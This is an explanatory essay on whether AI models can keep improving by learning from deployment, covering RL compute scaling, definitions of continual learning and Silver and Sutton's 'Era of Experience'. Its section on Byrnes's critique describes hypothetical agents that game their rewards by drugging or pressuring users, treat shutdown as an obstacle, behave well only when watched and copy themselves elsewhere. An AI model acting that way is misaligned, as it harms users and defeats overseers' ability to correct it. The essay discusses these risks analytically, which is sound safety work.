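# Learning from deployment as a way to keep improving AI models

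## How models are trained today and why reinforcement learning runs may slow

Developers currently train a language model and then release it in a fixed form. The model may handle millions of requests without getting better at any of them until the developer releases a new version. Several researchers propose that models should keep learning after release from deployment experience, meaning the record of what a model did in real use, what happened next and how users reacted.

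Learning from deployment is appealing partly because of a worry about how models are trained today. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how the model changes. Developers have increased the computing power used for RL (the "compute") very quickly, and there is a simple arithmetical reason to think they can't keep doing so.

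### From pretraining to release

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Through training, the weights come to encode facts, such as that a loop over `range(5)` in Python stops at 4. The context is the text supplied to the model within one session, such as a request to fix a bug, the files opened so far, and the latest error message. When the session ends, the context is gone and the weights are unchanged.

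Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its general knowledge. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that, at each position in an enormous body of text, the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a recent example from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. Xiaomi pretrained its larger model, which has about a trillion weights, on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, code and some images and audio. It then continued training on a mixture that included records of AI agents at work, followed by a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. People in the field call most of what follows pretraining "post-training", a loose label that makes it hard to measure reinforcement learning alone.

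The next stage is RL. Suppose the task is to fix a function that misreads dates. The environment consists of the task, the tools and the scoring rule. In this example, it includes a code repository containing the broken function, a terminal for running commands, and hidden tests. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. Given the bug report, it might open the date-parsing file with probability 0.7 and run the existing tests with probability 0.3. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first command to the submitted fix. The reward is the score for that attempt, say 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail.

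How does a score become a change in the weights? The Chinese developer DeepSeek sets out a common method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The model makes a whole group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If 4 attempts out of 16 repair the date function, the average is 0.25, so every success counts as +0.75 and every failure as −0.25. The weights then shift to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed ones less so. If all sixteen pass, or all sixteen fail, every difference is zero and the group carries no lesson. Xiaomi filters such groups out. (So a task that the model always solves has stopped being useful, which matters later.)

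The attempts should also come from the model in training. A rollout by the current version on the date bug is on-policy data, while one by last month's version is off-policy and may consist of moves the current version would hardly ever make. Large runs relax this rule to save time. DeepSeek generates a big batch of rollouts and updates the model several times on it, so the data is slightly off-policy by the last update. To keep training stable, DeepSeek ignores failed attempts once the current model has moved too far from the version that produced them.

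This process is expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that in each step of its run, Xiaomi made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, producing about 25,000 rollouts and around 3 billion tokens before updating the weights. RL on the larger model cost $2.6 million. Producing the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of that, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for the rest. Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

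This is a fixed RL run, in which the developer prepares the tasks beforehand and finishes training before releasing the model. The developer then freezes the weights, releases the model and starts work on a successor. The successor can build on an earlier model. DeepSeek built V3.2 from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), trained it on about 944 billion more tokens to adapt it to a way of handling long texts that takes less compute, and then redid the post-training. OpenAI seems to have built much more on a single base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from January 2026, the o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all rest on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL compute. This account comes from an outside analyst, not OpenAI. If it's right, it shows how much a developer can gain from RL without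 pretraining a new base model.

### The compute crossover

RL had so much room to grow because it started as a tiny share of training costs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *How well does RL scale* that training the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) cost about 1.01 times as much as training the base model alone. At that level, a developer could spend ten times as much on RL and raise the total cost by only about 9%.

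RL compute is total training compute, *C*, multiplied by the fraction of it that goes to RL, *s*, so a developer can increase it by raising either one. The total grows as fast as the developer can get chips, but the fraction can't exceed 100%. With the total fixed, raising the fraction from 1% to 100% would multiply RL compute by 100, while raising it from 50% to 100% would only double it.

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows 100-fold a year, while pretraining compute grows 5-fold a year.

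| Months from start | Pretraining compute | RL compute | RL growth over the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | – |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 10× |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 10× |
| 18 | 11 | 10 | 10× |
| 24 | 25 | 25 | 2.5× |
| 30 | 56 | 56 | 2.2× |

RL compute starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute grows by a factor of 20 a year, so the two are equal after about 18 months. This point is called the compute crossover. In the last two rows, the developer keeps the split even, so RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. The developer could instead put nearly all of its compute into RL, but that would at most double RL compute, which would take under three months at the old pace.

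Progress would continue after that point, but RL compute would contribute less to it each year. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, which is roughly the pattern in the curves OpenAI has published for mathematics problems. Growing RL compute 100-fold a year would then bring two such gains a year, while growing it 5-fold would bring 0.7, about a third as much.

Josh You made this argument in May 2025 in *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. OpenAI had indicated that o3 took ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and he took this to mean RL compute. Total training compute for frontier models was growing about 4-fold a year. If jumps like the one from o1 to o3 continued, he wrote, RL compute would soon catch up with that of the largest training runs,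 "perhaps within a year", and its growth would then slow to the 4-fold rate.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew the starting point. The best clue was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with scores close to o1's. One estimate put its RL stage at 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or about $1 million, which is 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The RL stages of Nvidia's and Microsoft's reasoning models were much smaller, at under 1% and under 0.01% of pretraining cost respectively. But those models had learned partly from the written-out reasoning of other companies' models, so they're a poor guide to the cost of advancing the frontier.

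The missing figure has a fairly small effect on when RL compute would catch up with total compute. At You's growth rates, the ratio of RL compute to total compute rises by a factor of about 250 a year. A hundredfold gap would close in ten months and a thousandfold gap in fifteen, so a tenfold error in the starting gap moves the catch-up date by five months. The growth rate is a shakier input because it rests on one pair of models.

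### How large RL's share has become

Some developers report that they have reached the crossover or come close to it. The clearest statement is in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, scaled up RL 20-fold on an unchanged pretrained model and says that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base had. It also says that scores on its internal coding benchmark kept rising as it scaled. xAI made a vaguer claim earlier. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* relays the company's description of that training as being at "pretraining scale". Taken literally, this would mean that xAI had reached the crossover, but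 that is hard to judge without absolute numbers.

By the time it trained Composer 2.5, a later model, Cursor had little room left to raise the share of compute it spent on additional training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That figure isn't for RL alone, but however a developer at 85% divides the work, it can raise the combined share by less than a fifth. Cursor has announced that it will next train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor doesn't give the limited room in the share as its reason, but only a larger total could now increase the compute for additional training by much.

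Other developers spend much less on RL relative to pretraining. DeepSeek put its post-training budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, which it presented as unusually high for an open model. Xiaomi reports its RL spending in dollars but its pretraining in tokens, so comparing them takes some guesswork. If we assume the common rule of six operations per token for each active parameter (42 billion for this model) and the price that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's pretraining, Xiaomi's pretraining would have cost around $15 million and RL about a sixth of that. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. At the low end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists 763 GPU-hours for the final RL run out of roughly 53,000 recorded, or 1.4%.

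So developers reach the crossover at different times, and the largest ones publish too little for outsiders to tell which of them have passed it.

It's also not obvious that a developer should go as far as an even split between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which small models had a fixed compute budget to divide between the two. For a model of 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because RL was mostly wasted on a weak base model and more useful on a good one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a less encouraging theoretical result, in which pretraining always takes the largest share and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. If anything like this held for large models, RL's fast growth would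 end before the crossover, because raising its share would stop being worthwhile somewhere below half. That is very uncertain, since the evidence comes from a mathematical model and from networks some fifty thousand times smaller than Xiaomi's. Cursor's choices don't settle the question either way, because someone else had already trained the base model for Composer 2.5.

### What the argument depends on

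Ord's argument predicts slower progress only to the extent that progress came from compute. He concedes that most of the improvement in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slows. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a 2026 reply to Ord, adds that the evidence on how RL scales is thin and that RL has probably become more efficient in its use of compute. Efficiency gains can be large. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a research assistant, trained on more carefully constructed tasks, that matched an earlier system's average score after 140 training steps instead of 1,900, at about a seventeenth of the cost. Improvements on that scale, if they kept coming and worked for the largest models, would far outweigh the one doubling left after the crossover. It would be rash to count on them, since catching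 up with an existing system is easier than getting ahead of every system.

A developer could also enlarge its final training run by cutting experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each use most of their research compute for experiments and other work outside the final run. But the final run's share of compute also has a ceiling, so raising it would give a one-time increase, and developers presumably find better algorithms through those experiments.

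The argument also assumes there will be enough tasks to spend the compute on, which may be too optimistic. You raised this problem in 2025, noting that suitable problems are limited and that it may be hard to find, write or generate enough varied ones. *DEEPRUBRIC* provides a small but clear example. With a pool of 9,000 tasks, training beyond about one pass brought no benefit and sometimes did harm. With 18,000 tasks, a longer run helped again, though it raised the average score by only about a point (from 68.3 to 69.4).

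Developers can manufacture tasks, and DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. The difficulty is quality. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They found that it was hard to increase the supply without lowering quality, and that models tricking the scoring rule was a leading concern. If good tasks run out first, RL will slow before the crossover, and extra chips won't fix it. This is one reason to look at deployment, where users bring new tasks every day.

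## What counts as learning from deployment

Doing users' tasks makes a model better only if it learns something from them. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, and the company's tests pass only if the test database is running. On Monday the agent runs the tests, they fail, and it spends twenty minutes finding out why. It has learned something from deployment if on Tuesday it starts the database straight away, instead of spending another twenty minutes finding out why again.

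A model learns from deployment when three conditions hold. The information has to come from real use, such as a failed test run at a customer's company. The improvement has to persist into later sessions. And the information has to change what the model does, so a log of the failure doesn't count if it never gets back to the model.

None of this requires the model's weights to change. The question here is whether deployment can keep making models more capable, and if a note helps a model do later work better, the company has gotten that improvement. Some people would object that this isn't learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, treats learning as a change to the model's weights. It compares a chatbot with stored memories to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. That comparison is a fair description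 of how stored memories work.

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, give a definition that covers both routes. They describe a learner by its weights, θ, and its stored state, *s*, meaning the notes, saved procedures and other records that the surrounding software can feed back to the model. An update rule *U* takes both, along with some experience *e*, and returns new versions:

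(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*)

Writing a note changes *s* but not θ, while reinforcement learning changes θ. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* suggests asking of any reported gain, "what state was allowed to change?"

Changing a model's weights doesn't count as learning from deployment unless the changes persist. Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it is in use, based on the input it is handling. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of updating a model, includes a version that resets the weights after every input, so no change carries over to the next one.

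### Similar things that don't count

Several familiar techniques would also get the database started without meeting all three conditions.

If the agent thought for longer, it might work out on Monday that the tests need a database, but it would have to work that out again on Tuesday. Extra thinking leaves both θ and *s* unchanged unless something saves the answer.

In-context learning has the same problem. If a user types "start the database first", the agent complies only until the session ends. This is easy to miss in published results. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on chains of five related work assignments. Completion rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points when agents received feedback on a failed submission and could try once more. Part of that gain comes from repairing the failed submission, which doesn't show that the agent would do better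 on the next assignment.

Looking up documents is harder to classify. If the company's handbook explains the database, the agent will do the right thing on both days. But somebody else wrote the handbook, and the hundredth lookup works no better than the first. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls this kind of retrieval the most widely deployed form of "continual learning", though "a slightly different beast". It seems more useful to separate a store that only people write from one that the agent adds to based on its own work. An agent that adds its own entries to the handbook in this way is learning from deployment.

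A developer could also build a practice repository with a stopped database and use it for RL before release. The lesson would persist and change behaviour, but it would come from a task the developer had to think of. (If the developer built the repository because customers' logs showed agents getting stuck on databases, the information did come from real use, by a roundabout route.)

Ordinary retraining on new web text doesn't count as learning from deployment, for a similar reason. The next version might know about the database because a programmer wrote a blog post about it, but it would not have learned from the agent's own attempt on Monday.

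### When learning becomes a scaling axis

The database lesson is a one-time gain. Deployment experience must meet a fourth condition to count as a scaling axis like pretraining compute. More experience must keep producing more capability, at a rate developers can predict.

Much of the case for continual learning is about keeping up with a changing world. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system will get worse if its developers stop updating it after training, because users, software and goals change around it. They demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning keeps performing well. That's a good reason to keep learning, but an input that only maintains a system's performance isn't a scaling axis.

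Growth also requires lessons to carry over to new tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this as forward transfer. It trains a model on a series of subjects and, before training on each new one, subtracts the original model's score on that subject from the trained model's score. If the original model gets 50% on finance questions and the model trained on other subjects gets 56%, the forward transfer is 6 points. A lesson about one company's database probably has close to zero forward transfer on other companies' tasks.

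*Teach and Grow* (2026) proposes a scaling law for experience in robots. It predicts that, with the underlying model held fixed, errors on future tasks will fall as a power of the amount of reusable experience, down to some floor. With an exponent of 0.3, for instance, every tenfold increase in experience would halve the error above the floor. Each stored experience counts toward the amount according to a score between 0 and 1, which depends on, among other things, how reliable it is and how much it adds to what the robot already has. A thousandth copy of the same lesson would therefore count for very little. This is a clearer prediction than most proposals make, but it needs measurements to support it.

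In *Experience Scaling*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed deployment experience as a new scaling axis and tested it in a simulation where a Llama 3 model answered exam questions. The model condensed what it had seen into notes that other copies could use. On biology questions that weren't in the store of notes, the model did 4.6% better with the notes than without them. When questions repeated, accuracy rose and then levelled off as the store filled up. Without regular condensing, the notes accumulated and eventually made the answers worse. The notes helped, but a scaling axis needs performance to keep improving as experience grows, and here it levelled off.

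The most precise curve comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance. Five models worked on 134 long tasks, such as optimisation problems and large changes to software, for 12 hours at a time. They could test their work as they went and submit it for scoring by a hidden judge. Averaged over all tasks, a model's best score so far closely followed this formula:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

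Here *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and β sets how steep the climb is. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point on a 100-point scale. With made-up values of 60 for the ceiling, 2 hours for the halfway time and 1 for β, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 51 after 12 and 55 after 24.

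That is predictable improvement from experience, though the gains shrink as scores approach a ceiling, and a best-so-far score can't go down. The larger limitation is that each run started afresh, on tasks ByteDance had prepared. *EdgeBench* therefore supports the scaling condition within a single long session, but doesn't show whether experience accumulates from one job to the next.

### Where, for whom and how soon

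Proposals that meet the definition differ in where they store what the model learned. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026), whose company LangChain sells tools for building agents, lists three places: the weights, the harness and the context. The harness is the program that runs the model, along with its built-in tools and instructions. By context, he means notes and settings outside the harness. The database lesson could be stored as a small change in the weights, an automatic check in the agent's code or a line in a notes file. Developers can also combine these. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that RL can improve how agents use the experience they have stored.

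Proposals also differ in who benefits. Notes mostly serve one user, team or organisation, while a change to the weights usually reaches everyone who uses the agent. However, Chase points out that a developer could in theory train a small add-on to the weights for each user. Notes can also be shared more widely. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that stores of experience kept their value when a different model used them, so an organisation could give one agent's experience to all its agents.

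How well learning from deployment scales depends heavily on whether the developer pools it across users. If a million users each have 100 sessions a year and the learning stays private, each user's copy learns from 100 sessions a year. If the developer pools it, one model learns from 100 million, but the lessons then have to be useful to users other than the ones they came from.

The remaining difference is how soon the learning takes effect. An agent can write a note in the middle of a task and use it minutes later. It can also review its recent traces, the logs of its sessions, in a separate job afterwards, which the makers of the OpenClaw agent call "dreaming". Changes to the weights tend to take longer, taking effect anywhere from hours later to the next release. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that doesn't wait for a release and instead trains on single rollouts in the background while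 the agent stays in use.

### Hard cases

| Case | From real use? | Persists? | Changes what the model does? | Scales with use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot remembers a user's name | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| A yearly release trained partly on last year's chats | Yes | Yes | If the chats made a difference | Unknown |
| A coding model updated several times a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
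| An agent writes itself a manual | Yes | Yes | If it follows the manual | Unknown |
| A model trained by self-play in a simulator | No | Yes | Yes | No, with compute instead |

A chatbot that remembers Anna's name has learned from deployment, but only slightly. It would be awkward to exclude her name but include other facts about her, such as that her board wants every report on one page. Zhao and colleagues count users' preferences among the kinds of knowledge that an agent should carry from one assignment to the next. But storing millions of users' names in separate files doesn't make the chatbot better at anything else, so the popularity of a memory feature is not evidence of a scaling axis.

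Whether yearly releases count is more contentious. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes frequent new versions of frontier models as "release cadence, not continual learning". That seems too strict here. If last year's chats made this year's model better, the model learned from deployment, though slowly. Behdin and colleagues also accept periodic retraining as learning, though they would prefer the system to decide when to update.

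The harder problem with a yearly release is working out how much the chats improved the model. A new version may also use more compute and better algorithms, so a higher score could come from any of the three. To find out, the developer would have to train the same model with and without the chats. What the developer takes from the chats also matters. A developer who uses only the users' questions, as new practice tasks, discards the record of what happened next and how users reacted.

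A coding model updated several times a day is the clearest case of learning from deployment. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor retrains its autocomplete model on users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. At two hours a cycle, such a model could go through more than 4,000 rounds of correction in a year, compared with one for a model released yearly. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* claims that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Cursor's system seems to contradict this, unless "online" means after every single request.

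Even so, frequent updates don't show that capability keeps growing with more feedback. The updates might mostly keep the model current with changes in programmers' habits and software libraries, or most of the gain might come in the first few weeks. Plotting scores on a fixed set of unseen tasks against the amount of feedback would show whether capability is still growing.

An agent that writes itself a manual counts as learning from deployment only if the manual improves its later work. Zhao and colleagues caution that stored state doesn't by itself make an agent more capable, so developers can test the manual by removing it and running similar tasks again. For this learning to scale, new pages have to keep helping with new work, and the levelling off that Yin and colleagues saw is a reason to doubt that they will. The same manual wouldn't count if the agent had written it during practice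 tasks before release, because it could then grow only as fast as the developer's supply of good practice tasks.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, became very strong through self-play in a simulator, and its weights stayed fixed in competition. More self-play can bring more skill, but it uses the developer's training compute, so after the compute crossover it can grow only as fast as any other RL. With deployment experience, customers pay for the attempts. Rollouts were nearly half the cost of Xiaomi's RL run, so the developer could save a substantial amount, but it would still have to pay for updating the weights, and a customer's task normally yields one attempt instead of sixteen.

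## Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released as a preprint in April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton forecast that AI agents will soon learn mostly from what happens when they act, and much less from what people have written. Both are prominent in reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

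1. High-quality human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the sources that can improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. A system that only imitates people can't go beyond what people know.
3. The data that an agent generates by acting gets better as the agent does.
4. Measured consequences, such as exam results or a falling heart rate, can supply the reward.
5. Therefore, experience will come to outweigh human data as a source of improvement.

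### What such an agent would do

Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from chatbots in four ways, and their example of a health assistant illustrates all of them.

The assistant would have a stream of experience, one continuing sequence of actions and observations lasting months or years. It could notice that a user sleeps badly whenever she trains late, and recommend a hard week now so that she is fitter in the summer.

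The agent would also act and observe outside the conversation. It would read data from the user's wearable devices, run code and operate other software, so it wouldn't depend on her to describe everything.

The rewards would be grounded, meaning that they would come from the effects of the advice, such as a change in the user's resting heart rate. At present, an expert often reads a model's answer and judges whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits how good the agent can become, because raters won't reward a strategy if they can't see its value. People can still supply grounded rewards, as long as they report a consequence. For example, a chef can give grounded feedback on a cake recipe after eating the cake, but not after only reading the recipe.

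Finally, the assistant would plan from experience, using a world model that predicts the effects of its actions. Suppose it predicts that joining a gym would lower the user's resting heart rate from 70 to 66, and that a health podcast would lower it to 69, so it recommends the gym. Two months later her heart rate is 69, and the assistant corrects its model before planning again. Silver and Sutton think an agent needs to test its predictions against reality in this way to abandon mistaken ideas. They note that an agent that had learned to imitate the reasoning of people a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and more imitation wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

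### Human data and the limits of imitation

The first premise is hard to check. Silver and Sutton describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing" but give no measurements. A series of OpenAI models, apparently built on GPT-4o, improved without a new base model. That is consistent with a slowdown, but it could also be because RL was the cheaper way to improve at the time. Cursor's plan to train a much larger model from scratch suggests that some developers still expect large gains from pretraining.

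The premise about imitation is true only in a narrow sense, because a model can outperform each of the people it imitates. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right about 90% of the time, so it would beat all three by imitation alone. But it couldn't find the cause of a disease that none of them understands, which would require testing new ideas. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton likewise argues that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries.

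Current models don't rely on imitation alone, though. When hidden tests score a model's bug fixes during RL, the evaluation comes from the tests. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton on his podcast, makes a related reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He sees imitation and RL as complementary, with pretraining giving RL a starting point. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which civilisation needed on the way to renewable energy. In the same way, human data may be a necessary step even if it can't take AI all the way. Patel's view seems right, and it fits Silver and Sutton's own main example.

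### What AlphaProof shows

That example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through RL. The human proofs therefore made up about a thousandth of the total.

AlphaProof supports the idea that self-generated data improves with the agent. Early in training, the program's attempts at hard theorems all fail, so it learns nothing from them. Once it can prove some of the easier theorems, some of its attempts at harder ones succeed and others fail, and it can learn from that mixture.

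This works only if harder tasks keep arriving. In a game like chess, self-play provides them because the opponent improves along with the player. A deployed coding agent depends on its customers for them. If customers keep sending the same sort of date bug, the agent will soon fix it every time and stop learning from it. They may well send harder work as the agent gets better, but that depends on what they need done.

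AlphaProof also has an unusually good reward. It wrote proofs in a formal language, so a proof checker can immediately check whether every step follows from the ones before. The checker costs little to run and can handle millions of attempts.

Most jobs have nothing like this. Suppose a marketing agent rewrites a company's emails in March, and sales rise by 5% in April. Sales are a grounded signal, and Silver and Sutton list them among many quantities that could serve as rewards. But the company also cut its prices in March, and a competitor closed. The sales figure is accurate, but the company can't tell from it whether the emails helped, let alone which sentence in them did. (Value functions, which estimate future reward from the present situation, are a standard way to cope with the delay between an action and its result.) The fourth premise is therefore true if it means that measurable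 consequences exist almost everywhere. It's much less certain that they're informative enough to learn from at anything like AlphaProof's rate.

The conclusion is similarly ambiguous. Experience could easily exceed human data in volume. At the pace of Xiaomi's RL run, about 10,000 steps would produce as many tokens as its pretraining used. But the important measure is how much a model learns from each token, and sixteen attempts at one bug are much more alike than sixteen web pages.

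AlphaProof also learned in a laboratory rather than while serving customers, so it is evidence for learning from experience but not for learning from deployment.

### Can users steer the reward?

An agent that maximised a single number, such as steps walked, would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to what each user asks for. When a user types "improve my fitness", a neural network picks out relevant measurements and combines them. In a simplified form, the reward might be

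*r* = *w*₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + *w*₂ × (hours of sleep) + *w*₃ × (steps)

Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for actions that increase *r*, while at the upper level, the user's satisfaction changes the coefficients. If the assistant keeps sending her for walks at 11 pm and she complains that she's exhausted, the system lowers *w*₃ and raises *w*₂. In this way, a few complaints could direct a great deal of learning from sensor data.

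Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in an adjustable reward, because users could gradually correct a bad one. They argue that in the old thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the AI's goal long before that happened.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan would fail. He works full-time on aligning RL agents, meaning getting them to pursue what their designers intended. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of RL agents, which makes his objection more interesting than a general doubt about RL.

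The first problem Byrnes raises is specification gaming, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way that nobody wanted. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. If it includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can pressure the user into giving good ratings. Byrnes imagines a hundred signals with a coefficient for each and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adjusting the coefficients only replaces one flawed reward with another.

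Developers already deal with smaller versions of this by watching the agent, switching it off when it misbehaves and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while anyone was watching, so developers would see signs of trouble too late to correct it.

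A further difficulty is goal misgeneralisation. An agent of this type chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, and that estimate can differ from the true reward in unfamiliar situations. Normally the reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer. Limiting the reward to the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that was a large part of the appeal.

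Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. Silver and Sutton concede in their paper that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and in a podcast passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes argues that even if a neural network can learn a subtler reward than any formula, it needs its own training data and training objective, and the agent can exploit those too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, he adds that open-ended learning would bring further severe alignment problems.

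Byrnes seems right that a two-level reward doesn't solve the alignment problem. How much that matters depends on whether people can notice the harm and undo it in time. With today's fitness app, the company would probably notice the paint shaker. It's much less clear that the people checking an agent could correct it if it planned better than they did. But the forecast that experience will make agents more capable could still be right. Byrnes himself expects RL agents to produce impressive demonstrations and large profits even without a solution to the alignment problem, which is why he's worried.

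### The big world hypothesis

Sutton also wants models to learn after release because of what he and Khurram Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). As a result, the agent can't represent the best possible policy, according to Amii (2023), the Alberta research institute where Javed presented the idea.

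A hypothetical delivery robot shows why this implies learning that never stops. The robot has room in its memory for 1,000 streets, but its city has 100,000. If its memory is fixed, it can navigate only 1% of the city. If it can keep learning, it can store the 1,000 streets around it and replace them as it moves, so it can nearly always find its way. Continual learning helps even if the city never changes, because the city is too big for the robot to store all at once.

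However, the robot keeps up by forgetting old streets as it learns new ones, so it knows no more streets after a year than after a day. The hypothesis is therefore a good argument for continual adaptation, but a much weaker one for learning from deployment as a scaling axis, because that requires lessons to accumulate. A language model can also get some of the same benefit without changing its weights, by looking up the right files for each job.

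In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to make the hypothesis exact. They treat the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, so the environment is always bigger than the agent. They give the agent a goal called interactivity, which is to behave in increasingly complex ways that it can still predict from its past. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much lower the agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops.

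Under this goal, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the goal rewards continued adaptation, so the result doesn't show that an agent has to keep learning to be good at a task such as fixing bugs. Continued adaptation also proved difficult in the experiments for deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, while simpler linear networks did better as they got larger.

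According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Javed and Sutton argue that even bigger simulators will never catch up with the world, because the world gets more complex as computing power grows. The same work contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models converge on the same picture of reality as they get larger and solve more tasks. If that hypothesis is right, an agent could learn in a rich enough simulator and then work in the real world without further training. Nobody has settled which view is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between tasks such as walking on rough ground and negotiating with a supplier.

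### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver and Sutton have since started separate companies, and the two differ on this question.

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's premise is the big world hypothesis, and its algorithms learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

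Learning from a live stream is difficult partly because much of the stream is noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's first research post on the subject. Standard training methods attribute an error to all the weights, so the network gradually absorbs the noise. The lab's method, NetworkIDBD, learns to give credit only to signals that help with prediction. For example, an agent forecasting a room's temperature from a thermostat and a randomly flickering light should learn to ignore the light. In the lab's own tests, which were far smaller in scale than a trillion-parameter model, the method found the real pattern where standard training failed.

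In a podcast interview, Sutton rejects synthetic data as an alternative to learning from experience. He calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" and argues that there can be no synthetic data "for other people's minds" (The Next Web, *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is "a big mistake"*, August 2026).

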